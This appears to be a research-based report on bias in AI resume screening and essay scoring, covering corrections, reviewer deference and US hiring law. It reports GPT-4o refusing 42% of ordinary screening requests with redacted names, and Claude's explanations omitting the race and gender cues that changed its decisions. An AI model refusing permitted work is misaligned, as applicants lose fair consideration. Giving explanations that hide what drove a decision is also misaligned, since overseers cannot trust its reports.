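Essays written by language models also carry such signs. In *Algorithmic Tradeoffs, Applied NLP, and the State-of-the-Art Fallacy* (2025), software trained to predict applicants' backgrounds attributed 74% to 90% of machine-written essays to people with college-educated parents, although only about half of the real applicants had such parents. Using AI may therefore make a poorer applicant's essay read more like a richer applicant's.

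### Who submits AI-written essays

Sounding like a richer applicant doesn't seem to help much. In *The Digital Divide in Generative AI*, Lee, Borchers and colleagues (2026) analysed 81,663 applications to a selective US engineering school from 2020 to 2024. They estimated the share of machine-written text by comparing the wording of each essay with essays from before ChatGPT and essays written by GPT-4o. They counted applicants who had application fee waivers as lower-income.

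In 2024, estimated AI use averaged 10.2% for lower-income applicants and 8.0% for the others. About 40% of both groups showed no detectable AI text, so lower-income applicants were no more likely to use AI, but they were more likely to use it heavily. Of the lower-income applicants, 22.7% had estimates above 13%, compared with 18.7% of the others. These estimates are better for comparing groups than for judging individuals, because essays written before ChatGPT also averaged about 3% to 5%.

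Applicants with more AI text did worse, even after adjustment for grades, test scores and other characteristics. At an estimated 13% AI text, the odds of success (admission or a place on the waiting list) were 22% lower for lower-income applicants and 11% lower for the others. Lee and colleagues describe the penalty as twice as large for lower-income applicants, but those applicants started with much lower odds. Applied to each group's overall success rate, these reductions would lower it from 12.3% to about 9.8% for lower-income applicants and from 26.3% to about 24.0% for the others. Both groups lose about two and a half percentage points, which is a much larger share of the lower-income group's chances.

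The study can't establish that AI use caused these losses. Applicants who relied on AI may have had weaker applications in ways the data didn't capture. Lee and colleagues also suggest that richer students may blend AI text in more skilfully, or that readers may be more suspicious of polished writing from a poorer applicant. Researchers could test the last explanation by giving readers the same essay with and without a fee waiver on the application.

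### Suspicious readers and AI detectors

*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) provides more direct evidence that readers' suspicion matters. It covers 7,462 applications to a US master's programme in public policy that banned AI-written essays. The commercial detector GPTZero classified at least one essay as primarily AI-written for 56% of applicants in 2025 (69% of international applicants and 39% of domestic ones).

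Application essays improved after ChatGPT appeared, mostly in grammar, style and clarity. But Isley and colleagues found that in 2023 and 2024, each AI-written essay was associated with a chance of admission 1.5 percentage points lower among otherwise similar applicants. For a typical AI user, the total difference was about 3.5 points. When the researchers also compared essays of similar quality, the difference was 2.6 points per essay.

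The programme didn't screen essays with a detector, so any penalty for AI use had to come from readers who recognised it. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to rate the quality of up to 100 essays each and to say how likely it was that AI had written them. Of the essays that the officers thought were probably AI-written, GPTZero classified about 68% the same way. Quality ratings were about 0.11 points lower for each step up the six-point scale of suspicion, after adjustment for the essay's measured quality. GPTZero's classification made no clear difference to the ratings. An honest applicant whose essay sounds like AI may therefore be marked down as much as someone who broke the rule.

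About half of the essays in the experiment were AI-written, and the results imply that the officers suspected roughly 70% of those and a third of the human-written ones. If fewer essays were AI-written, honest applicants would make up a larger share of the suspects. For example, if 250 of 1,000 essays were AI-written, officers suspecting essays at the same rates would flag about 175 of those and 250 of the other 750, so most of the suspected essays would be people's own work.

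GPTZero produced far fewer false positives, flagging almost none of the essays from before ChatGPT. Isley and colleagues found no sign that it wrongly flagged international applicants more often than others, although earlier research had found that AI detectors were biased against non-native English writers. However, GPTZero also flags human writing that has been rewritten by AI, so a flag doesn't show whether an applicant had AI invent the essay or rewrite their own in better English.

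Even a perfect detector would affect groups unequally if they use AI at different rates. If the master's programme had rejected everyone with a flagged essay in 2025, about 31% of international applicants and 61% of domestic ones would have remained, an impact ratio of 0.5. The programme could defend this policy if it wants to measure unaided writing, but less easily if it mainly reads the essays to learn about applicants' experience and plans.

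Several language models favoured machine-written resume summaries, so one that scores university application essays may also favour the AI-written essays that human readers penalise.

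## Which corrections work, and does a human reviewer help?

In tests on hiring, hiding a candidate's name from a language model has reduced bias more than telling the model to ignore it. Editing the model's internal numbers also reduced bias, but this requires full access to the model. For essays, extra training data and fixed score adjustments can correct marks that are too harsh or too generous overall, but may not change the gaps between groups. People who review the software's recommendations seem to correct much less bias than policies on human oversight rely on them to correct.

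### Hiding the name

Hoffstedde and colleagues, whose models slightly favoured women for jobs in Japan, repeated their test after a privacy filter, a separate program made by OpenAI, had replaced every name with a placeholder. In the four models they could analyse, this removed 0.135 points of women's 0.139-point advantage.

That result was almost guaranteed, because the male and female versions of each resume differed only in the name and became identical without it. It confirms that the name caused the gap and that the filter recognises Japanese names, but it can't show how the models would treat real men and women, whose resumes differ in other ways.

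The fifth model, GPT-4o, refused 42% of the requests that contained the placeholder, apparently because of its safety filter. If an employer's software treated a refusal as a rejection, qualified people would lose interviews because their names were hidden.

Other cues can also remain after filtering. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, left names out and varied only details such as languages, volunteering and hobbies. They turned 100 resumes into 4,000 versions suggesting four ethnicities and two sexes in Singapore. The 18 models they tested could usually identify the intended group, and favoured the details associated with Chinese and white men. An employer could delete hobbies and lose little useful information, but a second language may be a qualification for the job.

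### Telling the model to be fair

Adding an instruction to the prompt is the easiest correction, and often the only one available to a company that rents a model from OpenAI or Anthropic. Hoffstedde and colleagues told their models in Japanese to disregard the candidate's name and gender completely, and not to infer gender from the name. Women's advantage fell from 0.162 to 0.137 points, which could be due to chance. They tried only one wording, so another may work better.

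Gerszberg and colleagues had no more success with older models. They tried adding a line about the company's values of diversity, equity and inclusion and asking the models for reasons, but neither consistently reduced the gender gaps. Asking for reasons also made the models 15% to 40% less likely to hire anyone, and Tan and colleagues found that asking for reasons may even increase bias.

An instruction can narrow the gap between groups and still make the decisions worse. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) tested two models on 65 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan or a promotion. It compared each answer with the model's answer to the same case with race and gender left out. The table shows the average distance between the two answers in log-odds, where each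 point multiplies or divides the odds of a yes by about 2.7.

| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Don't discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |

The instructions partly reduced the differences between groups, but each moved the answers further from those the model would have given without the demographic information. In a scholarship case, GPT-4.1 favoured men by default and women when told to answer as if it didn't know the applicant's race or gender. In an audit that compared only group averages, these instructions could have looked successful.

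Christian and Mazor got better results when they let the models consult a fresh copy of themselves that was given only a redacted version of the case. The models mostly accepted the copy's answer. But they rarely consulted it unprompted, and when told to ignore race and gender, they consulted it in only 24% to 30% of cases. GPT-4.1 left gendered pronouns in a third of those requests to the copy. A vendor could avoid both problems by having ordinary software redact every application before the model receives it, which is the same remedy as hiding names.

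### Instructions that fail with real company details

A vendor may test an anti-bias instruction, find no gap between groups, and still sell a biased product. Karvonen and Marks (2025) demonstrated this in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, using 111 real resumes from information technology. They gave each resume names and pronouns suggesting a Black or white man or woman, and asked LLMs whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt contained one of four anti-bias instructions, which ranged from a short reminder of discrimination law to several paragraphs on equal opportunity.

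With a simple prompt, the gaps were close to zero. The researchers then added the name of a real company, such as Meta or General Motors, and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap in interview rates for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 percentage points in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. The largest gap in any test was 12 points, and the gaps always favoured Black over white candidates and women over men.

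Part of the change may come from how many people the models accepted. With the simple prompt, the four open models accepted 86% to 95% of applicants, which limited how large a gap could be. With the company details, Mistral's acceptance rate fell to 40%. If its judgments followed a normal curve, the preference behind its 2-point gap would produce a gap of about 4 points at the lower rate. The actual gap was 11 points, so the details seem to have strengthened the preference as well.

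Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language on Meta's careers page was causing the gap, but deleting it made little difference. When the commercial models wrote a sentence or two of reasoning before answering, the gap with Meta's details disappeared. It returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates, as a selective employer might.

Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 resumes when the name and pronouns changed, but none of its explanations mentioned race or gender. In one pair, it described Tamika Williams' military background as transferable and recommended an interview. It rejected Todd Baker, who had the same resume, partly because of that background. A recruiter who read only one of these explanations would have no reason to suspect bias.

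*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) covers six models and three kinds of decision. It reports 22 gender biases that didn't appear in the models' stated reasoning, all in favour of women, and 21 racial or ethnic ones, all in favour of minorities.

### Editing the model's internal numbers

Karvonen and Marks then tried to remove the information inside the model. As a model reads a resume, each of its layers turns every word, or part of a word, into a long list of numbers. They looked for the direction in which these numbers move when a person's race changes, and held every resume at a neutral point along it. At each layer, the procedure for race is:

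1. Run the model on invented cases about Black people and white people, and average its numbers for each group.
2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each entry by its usual spread so that naturally large numbers don't dominate, and scale the result to a length of 1. The result is the race direction.
3. Measure how far each group's average lies along this direction, and take the midpoint as neutral.
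4. While the model screens a resume, measure how far its numbers lie along the direction and move them to the midpoint.

new numbers = old numbers − (position along the direction − midpoint) × direction

For example, suppose each list has only two numbers, with equal spreads, and the averages are (4, 5) for white people and (1, 1) for Black people. The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). The white average lies at 4 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 6.4 along this direction and the Black average at 1.4, so the midpoint is 3.9.

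Suppose that a resume produces (3, 4) with a white name and (1.2, 1.6) with a Black name. These lie at 5.0 and 2.0 along the direction. The edit moves both to (2.34, 3.12), so later layers receive the same numbers for both versions. Real lists have thousands of numbers, and a name may affect them in more than one direction, so some difference can remain.

Karvonen and Marks made the same edit for gender. In four open models, the edits kept the gaps below 2.5 points in every test and usually below 1 point. The edits also worked on resumes that had no names but listed an alumni network at either a historically Black college or a mostly white one. Karvonen and Marks had built the edits from cases with names, so the edits apparently captured something more general about race.

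Editing the models lowered their scores on MMLU, a general exam for language models, by 0.1 points for Mistral and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. These scores don't measure whether the edited models still picked the best applicants.

With the company details, the edit also raised Gemma-3 12B's acceptance rate from 53.5% to 67.0%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such shifts mainly to the removal of bias, but that can't explain all of this 13.5-point rise. Raising one group by 12 points to match another of equal size would lift the overall rate by only 6 points. The edit must also have made the model more lenient in general, so an employer would have to reset its cutoff.

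A company that uses GPT or Claude over the internet can't make such edits, because only the developer has access to the model's internal numbers. Karvonen and Marks tested only two races and two genders, on models from 2025 or earlier.

*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) suggests that internal checks are worthwhile even when a model's decisions look fair. Three small open models gave equal approval rates by race, yet an internal signal associated with race grew stronger from layer to layer. The researchers could reverse decisions in one of the models, Qwen2.5-14B, by adding to that signal. If a model's last layers normally suppress such a signal, a different prompt might let it affect decisions.

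### Is it lawful to adjust scores by group?

An employer could also leave the model unchanged and add points to the scores of the group it disadvantages. US law largely rules this out for race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. Since 1991, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law on job discrimination, has barred employers from adjusting scores or using different cutoffs on employment-related tests because of any of these traits. Whether a resume score counts as such a test is debatable. Even if it doesn't, giving someone extra points because of their race or sex would be hard to defend against a claim of disparate treatment.

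Hiding names carries less legal risk because the employer handles every application the same way. The internal edit is more like hiding names than adding points, since it also applies one procedure to everyone without using an applicant's group membership. A challenger could still object that its designers used race to build it.

### Balanced training data and synthetic essays

Developers who train their own essay scorers can balance the training essays across groups of pupils. Guo and colleagues narrowed the score gap between English language learners and other pupils this way, though perhaps by too much. Balancing also requires enough marked essays from small groups, which many developers lack.

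ETS researchers tried to fill that shortage with machine-written essays. Badola, Zhang and Li (2026), in *On the Representation of Racial and Ethnic Subgroups in AI-Generated Texts*, started with 10,875 marked essays by US students, 47% of them by White students and only 4% by Asian students. They gave GPT-4 or GPT-4o five essays by students of one group, all with the same mark. The model had to guess the group, then write new essays in a similar style that would earn that mark. The researchers added the new essays for every group except White students to the training set, keeping essays where the model had guessed the group correctly separate from those where it had guessed wrong.

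Each scorer was tested on 2,000 other student essays. The table shows its agreement with human marks and the standardized mean difference, which is positive when the scorer gave higher marks on average than people did.

| Synthetic essays added | Overall difference | Range across groups | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 | 0.15 to 0.18 | 0.826 |
| GPT-4, group guessed correctly | 0.03 | 0.02 to 0.05 | 0.826 |
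| GPT-4, group guessed wrongly | −0.01 | −0.02 to 0.02 | 0.829 |
| GPT-4o, group guessed correctly | 0.06 | 0.02 to 0.09 | 0.825 |
| GPT-4o, group guessed wrongly | 0.03 | 0.00 to 0.06 | 0.833 |

Badola and colleagues' synthetic essays brought the machine's marks closer to human ones without reducing agreement, but they didn't make its marking fairer between groups. The original scorer marked every group too high by nearly the same amount, and the synthetic essays mostly corrected this error. The paper concludes that the synthetic essays help to reduce bias, but the gap between the most and least favoured groups was 0.03 before and 0.03 to 0.07 afterwards.

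Essays based on a wrong guess worked about as well as those based on a right one. This makes it doubtful that the benefit came from capturing how each group writes. A useful control would add the same number of synthetic essays without reference to any group. Badola and colleagues also used the same 2,000 essays to choose the best version of each scorer and to measure its performance, which could make the results look slightly better than they are.

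### Fixed score offsets

If a scorer is consistently too harsh, a school can add a fixed amount to its marks. It needs a sample of essays that people have also marked:

offset = average human mark − average machine mark

corrected mark = machine mark + offset

*LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) proposes this correction for language models that haven't been trained on marked essays. The best of its five models, Llama 3.1 70B, marked 6,482 essays by English language learners on a scale from 1 to 5. When the prompt only named the qualities to mark, the model's grammar marks averaged 1.04 points below the human ones, while its cohesion marks averaged only 0.12 below. Adding 1.04 would raise a grammar mark of 2.5 to 3.54, or 3.5 to the nearest half point.

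Kucia and colleagues didn't test corrected marks, but we can estimate from their published figures that the offset would raise the kappa for grammar from 0.20 to roughly 0.5, well below the usual minimum of 0.7. An offset changes every essay's mark by the same amount, so it can't help when the model ranks essays in the wrong order or rarely gives marks near the ends of the scale.

For grammar, the researchers needed only five marked essays to detect that the model was too harsh, but measuring how harsh it was takes more essays. The model's errors in scoring grammar varied by about 0.6 points around their average, so an offset based on five essays could easily be wrong by half a point. With 100 essays, the margin of error would be about 0.12 points.

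An offset also applies only to the model and prompt it was measured with. On a different set of essays with a single overall mark, Llama 3.1 70B was 0.39 points too harsh when the prompt gave only the scale, and 0.05 points too harsh when it gave the full rubric. A school that switched from the scale-only prompt to the full rubric but kept the old offset would make its marks about a third of a point too generous.

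Now suppose that a scorer is harsher on one group. In an invented sample of 100 pupils, 20 are English language learners:

| | English language learners | Other pupils |
|---|---|---|
| Average human mark | 3.00 | 3.60 |
| Average machine mark | 2.50 | 3.40 |
| After one offset of 0.26 for everyone | 2.76 | 3.66 |
| After offsets of 0.50 and 0.20 | 3.00 | 3.60 |

The single offset corrects the overall average but leaves the average for English language learners 0.24 points too low. Separate offsets make both groups' averages match the human averages, but they give different scores to identical work. If the machine gives two pupils' essays 3.0 each, the English language learner ends up with 3.5 and the other pupil with 3.2, so only the English language learner would pass if the pass mark were 3.4.

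A pupil who is officially an English language learner but writes fluently would get the same bonus as one who struggles. If the human markers had been too lenient or too harsh with the group, the bonus would reproduce their error.

It may be fairer to correct the score for the quality that causes the gap. If the machine marks grammar too harshly for everyone, a larger grammar offset for all pupils helps most where the final mark depends on grammar. Nobody needs to know who wrote the essay to apply it. We can't tell from Kucia and colleagues' grammar result whether this would be enough, because every essay in that collection came from an English language learner.

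### Do reviewers correct a biased recommendation?

Employers often answer concerns about bias by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested this with 528 people recruited online in the United States. Participants read a job description and five resumes, and had four minutes to choose three candidates for an interview. Two of the candidates were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men. A separate group of raters judged these four about equally qualified. The fifth candidate was clearly unqualified.

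Participants had to choose three people, so those who avoided the unqualified candidate had to pick two from one group and one from the other. Each person did the task once without help and three times with simulated AI recommendations, some of which were biased. The researchers based the moderate bias on how three embedding models ranked similar resumes. In the severe version, the AI recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other.

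The table shows the estimated chance that a participant chose more white candidates, for eight well-paid, high-status jobs and eight low-paid ones.

| AI recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| One from each group | 49% | 54% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 75% | 70% |
| White candidates only | 90% | 85% |
| Moderate bias towards other candidates | 25% | 23% |
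| Other candidates only | 9% | 14% |

People treated the groups about equally without a biased recommendation, but when the AI gave them one, they largely followed it, whichever group it favored. When the bias was moderate, their choices didn't differ significantly from the AI's rates. When it was severe, they resisted slightly but still followed the recommendations about nine times in ten for high-status jobs.

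The design probably exaggerates how much a recruiter would defer to the software. Participants had little time and four equally good candidates, so following the recommendation didn't lower the quality of their choices, and some may have used it as a tiebreaker. The AI never recommended the unqualified candidate, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would catch an obvious mistake. The participants also weren't professional recruiters, though those with more hiring experience did no better. Still, large employers often have many similar applicants and little time for each, and this kind of deference would do the most harm under those conditions.

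*AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, a Brookings piece by members of the research team, argues that rules requiring a human in the loop are not enough. The experiment supports this argument for rules that only require someone to look at the recommendation before acting on it.

### What made people less likely to follow it

Distrusting the AI's recommendations gave people only limited protection from their bias. When the AI recommended only non-white candidates for high-status jobs, even participants who rated the recommendations as poor were 45 percentage points less likely to favour white candidates than without AI. People who said the recommendations weren't important to them changed their choices by only 4 points when a severe bias matched common stereotypes, but by 49 points when it went against those stereotypes, possibly because they recognised only the familiar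 kind of bias.

Wilson and colleagues also had some participants take an implicit association test before choosing candidates. The test, which some employers use in training, measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status. Taking it first shifted choices about 13 points towards candidates who didn't fit the stereotype for the job, such as Black men for high-status jobs.

This only weakly supports such training. None of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, and the shift could mean that people relied less on stereotypes without relying less on the AI. The test came minutes before the task, so the effect may fade over time.

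Showing people the bias may be more promising. Wilson and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with German and Turkish candidates in which people relied less on the recommendations once they noticed the bias. But a recruiter who handles one vacancy at a time may never see enough decisions to notice it. Aylin Caliskan, one of the researchers, says in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) that she doesn't want to put all the responsibility on users, because developers know the risks and need to reduce the bias.

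### Graders who see the machine's mark first

A grader who sees the machine's mark before reading an essay could be drawn towards it in the same way. We can't infer from the hiring experiment how strongly, since graders have a rubric and mark one essay at a time. If an essay deserves an 8 out of 12 and the machine gives it a 6, a grader who moves halfway towards the machine's mark would give it a 7.

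The shift would also hide the machine's mistake. Under Virginia Tech's two-point limit, an essay that got a 9 from an independent reader and a 6 from the AI would go to another reader. If the first reader saw the 6 before scoring and moved halfway toward it, they would give the essay a 7.5, which is within the limit, and no other reader would check it. High agreement between people and software is therefore poor evidence of accuracy if the people saw the software's marks.

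Schools could measure how much a machine's mark influences graders by having them score the same essays with no machine mark, with the real one, or with one lowered by a point, then comparing the results. A school that hasn't done this would be safer hiding the machine's mark until the grader has entered their own. This adds no reading time, but it gives up any time graders save by starting from the machine's mark.

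## What do hiring laws require, and what have the required audits shown?

US law forbids hiring tests that screen out one race or sex without good reason, which is called disparate impact, but it rarely makes employers publish how their tests treat different groups. New York City has required this for some hiring software since 2023, but few employers have published anything. Newer state laws mostly make employers tell applicants about the software. Since 2025 the federal government has largely stopped enforcing the ban on disparate impact, so rejected applicants have to sue to enforce it themselves.

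### The 1978 guidelines

In 1978 four federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which explain how the agencies judge whether a hiring test is lawful under Title VII. The guidelines apply to any procedure an employer uses as a basis for a hiring decision. The EEOC's *Select Issues*, guidance the agency published in 2023 and took off its website in January 2025, confirmed that these procedures include algorithms. It also warned employers that they could be liable for a vendor's tool even if the vendor had wrongly assured them it was fair.

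The EEOC's *Information on impact* (2010), the section of the guidelines on measuring impact, sets out the four-fifths rule. Federal agencies will "generally" treat an impact ratio below 0.8, but not a higher one, as evidence of adverse impact. But a smaller gap, such as a ratio of 0.85, can still count if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one, such as 0.75, may not count if it is based on only a few people. If an employer has not kept records and employs unusually few people from a group, the agencies may infer that its hiring process has an adverse impact.

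Under the guidelines' "bottom line" policy, the agencies usually examine the separate steps of a hiring process only if the final result shows adverse impact, so they can miss adverse impact caused by AI screening. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and software passes 300 of the men and 180 of the women. The women's pass rate is 0.6 times the men's. If interviewers then hire 30 of the men and 27 of the women, the overall ratio is 0.9, and the agencies would normally not examine the software. However, in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court held that people rejected at one step can sue even if the final figures are balanced.

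### Proving that a test is job-related

A disparate impact case under Title VII has three steps:

1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that it refused to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

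For the second step, the guidelines accept three kinds of evidence. A criterion-related study checks whether people with higher scores do the job better. A content study checks whether the test is a fair sample of the work, as a typing test is for a typist. A construct study checks whether the test measures a trait that matters for the job, such as spatial reasoning for a pilot.

Resume scorers are hard to validate with any of these studies. A resume isn't a sample of the applicant's work, and a vendor may not be able to name the trait that a language model's score measures. A criterion-related study would compare scores with job performance, but the employer has performance records only for people it hired. It could hire some applicants with low scores and compare their later work with that of high scorers, but few employers are likely to take that risk voluntarily.

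### The federal retreat

On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told federal agencies to "deprioritize enforcement" of laws to the extent that they impose liability for disparate impact (Mondaq, *EEOC Directs Closure of Pending Disparate Impact Charges*). The EEOC then told its staff to close, by the end of September, nearly all pending complaints based only on disparate impact, according to Bloomberg Law's *EEOC to Close Workers’ Disparate Impact Job Bias Charges* (2025). When a complaint also alleges intentional discrimination, the agency investigates only that allegation.

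This matters for software because vendors rarely intend to exclude anyone. Seyfarth notes that the EEOC's enforcement plan still makes AI in hiring a priority, but that the order makes it difficult for the agency to investigate technology that discriminates unintentionally. The agency can still act against a rule like iTutorGroup's alleged age cutoff, but mostly not against a model that has learned to mark down career gaps.

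In June 2026, the Justice Department went further. Its Office of Legal Counsel told the EEOC in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the guidelines are unconstitutional because they push employers to make decisions by race. The office argued that disparate impact should be used only to detect probable intentional discrimination. On its reading, courts should presume that hiring practices are job-related, and an employer need only show that a practice is a rational way to serve a valid business purpose. The applicant would have to prove that an alternative worked equally well, taking cost into account.

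Under that standard, an employer could defend almost any resume scorer that looked for skills or experience. An applicant who found a fairer version of the software would still struggle with the third step, because only the employer has the records needed to compare how well the two versions pick good workers.

The lawyers' concern about racial decision-making has some basis. New Haven threw out a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done better, and in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) the Supreme Court held that this was unlawful discrimination. An employer that discarded an AI shortlist because of its racial make-up could face the same claim. But the proposed presumption is hard to reconcile with Title VII, which requires the employer to "demonstrate" that the practice is job-related. According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, former EEOC leaders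 also object that the opinion relies heavily on Justice Scalia's solo concurrence in *Ricci*.

The OPM, the federal government's personnel office, has removed references to the guidelines from its own hiring regulations, and the EEOC may soon rescind its interpretive parts of them. A federal agenda from July 2026 projected a final rule in November that would take effect in January 2027, the National Law Review reported. The EEOC sent the proposal to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Rescission would remove the EEOC's version of the four-fifths rule, but statisticians and courts could still use the calculation, and New York City's law would still require impact ratios.

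### What applicants can still do

The opinion guides the executive branch and doesn't bind courts. Zheliabovskii (2026), in *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*, points out that private plaintiffs can still sue over disparate impact because Congress wrote that kind of claim into Title VII in 1991. An applicant must first complain to the EEOC. When the agency closes the complaint, it issues a "right to sue" letter, which gives the applicant 90 days to sue.

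Applicants lose an investigator. The EEOC can demand an employer's records before anyone has sued, whereas a private plaintiff must usually get past a motion to dismiss first. The plaintiffs in *Mobley* have had difficulty obtaining hiring data even after that. Challenging the EEOC's decision to drop a case doesn't look promising either. A woman named Cross complained that Amazon's delivery quotas disadvantaged female drivers, and Duane Morris' *The EEOC Can Chart Its Own Path* describes the outcome of her dispute with the EEOC as a win for the agency.

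This argument doesn't cover age claims, which rest on a different statute, the Age Discrimination in Employment Act. The Office of Legal Counsel expressly did not address disparate impact under that law. Workday claims that job applicants can't bring such cases, but that is a separate question for the courts.

### What New York City makes employers measure

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" to screen applicants or candidates for promotion unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. In a bias audit, an independent auditor uses a defined test to compare the tool's outcomes across groups. Before using the tool, the employer must also publish a summary of the audit and give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice.

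The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI to produce a simplified output, such as a score or recommendation, and that "substantially" assists or replaces human judgment. Under the city's rules, software meets that last condition only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors.

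An employer that says its recruiters give the score the same weight as other factors can therefore decide that the law doesn't apply, and it doesn't have to tell anyone. Participants in Wilson, Sim and colleagues' experiment mostly followed biased recommendations that they were free to ignore, so a score can in practice determine who gets an interview without meeting the city's definition.

An auditor counts as independent if it had no part in using, developing or distributing the tool, has no employment relationship with the employer or vendor during the audit, and has no financial interest in either. The company being audited may still choose and pay the auditor.

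The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined, so that Black men, for example, are compared with white women. The combined figures are a real strength of the law, because they can reveal a penalty like the one An and colleagues found for Black men but not for Black women. For a tool that passes or rejects people, the auditor uses ordinary selection rates. For a tool that gives scores, the rules substitute a scoring rate:

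scoring rate = members of the group who score above the median of all candidates / all members of the group

The impact ratio then compares these scoring rates, which use the median score as the cutoff. An employer rarely interviews half of its applicants, however, and the ratio falls as the cutoff gets stricter. If two equally large groups have normally distributed scores with averages 0.2 standard deviations apart, the audit would report a ratio of 0.85, but the ratio would be 0.70 if the employer interviewed only the top tenth. The employer could truthfully publish 0.85 even though its interview selections, based on the same scores, fail the four-fifths rule.

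The published summary gives the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants, the rates and ratios, and how many people's sex or race was unknown. Auditors are not allowed to fill in missing information by guessing from names. They may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Several employers can share one audit of a vendor's tool if each one that has used the tool contributes its own data, but the combined results could hide a poor ratio at one employer.

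### What the audits leave out

Local Law 144 doesn't require any figures on age or disability, so even full compliance wouldn't be evidence for or against the age claim in *Mobley*. It also doesn't require employers to check whether the tool picks good workers. Software that scored applicants at random would have near-perfect impact ratios in a large enough sample.

The law also sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although rejected applicants might use the figure in a lawsuit. The law relies on employers' fear of embarrassment and lawsuits, which can work only if employers publish their results.

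### How many employers published an audit

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for the required documents on the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants.

Fewer than 5% of the employers had posted an audit, but the rest weren't necessarily breaking the law. Some used no such software, and others may have decided that their tools fell outside the definition. SHRM's figures suggest that about one in ten US employers screened resumes with AI in early 2025. At that rate, roughly 39 employers in this sample would have used it, and 18 audits would mean that nearly half of them complied. However, large employers use screening software more, and the law also covers older statistical tools, so the number who should have published an audit could be much higher. Wright and colleagues' title refers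 to the difficulty of telling, from a website without an audit, whether an employer is breaking the law or has nothing to report.

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, has done little to check whether employers comply. State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli examined its work in audit 2024-N-6, published in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the audit called enforcement "ineffective". The agency had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while DiNapoli's auditors found 17 potential cases, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The city had not yet investigated those 17 cases, and some companies may account for more than one, so they don't establish that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law.

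The agency relied on complaints, and it had received only two. State auditors found one reason when they made test calls to the city's 311 helpline and operators sent three-quarters of them to the wrong place. A more basic reason is that rejected applicants seldom know that software was involved. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the agency has agreed to adopt most of the audit's recommendations.

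### Illinois and California

Illinois and California apply their ordinary discrimination laws to AI, and both let people pursue claims themselves. No state has copied New York City's requirement to publish impact ratios.

Illinois House Bill 3773 amended the state's Human Rights Act, effective 1 January 2026. An employer may not use AI in recruitment, hiring or promotion if it has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, and may not use zip codes as a proxy for such a group. It must also give notice that it uses AI for these purposes. Because the law covers effects, a claimant doesn't have to show that anyone meant to discriminate. The EEOC no longer pursues cases of this kind. Illinois doesn't require employers to test for discriminatory effects in advance.

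California's Civil Rights Council adopted regulations that took effect on 1 October 2025. They cover any computational process that makes an employment decision or helps a person make one, so they apply even when a recruiter has the final say. Employers must keep records from these systems for four years. Under the regulations, an agent can include a company that uses such a system to carry out part of an employer's role, which is close to the legal theory in the case against Workday.

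The regulations don't require bias testing, but they make it relevant evidence in a discrimination case, along with how recent and thorough it was, what it found and how the employer responded. Employers therefore have a reason to disclose good results, and may have to explain why they didn't test. However, the ruling that kept Workday's own tests privileged could help companies withhold their results.

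From 1 January 2027, California's privacy regulations also require employers to tell applicants before using technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decisions. These employers must explain the technology's role on request and, in some cases, let applicants opt out.

### What became of Colorado's law

Colorado passed the most ambitious state law in 2024 and repealed it before it took effect. The law would have required reasonable care from developers and users of "high-risk" AI, including hiring software, as well as annual impact assessments. Lawmakers postponed it to 30 June 2026, and on 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

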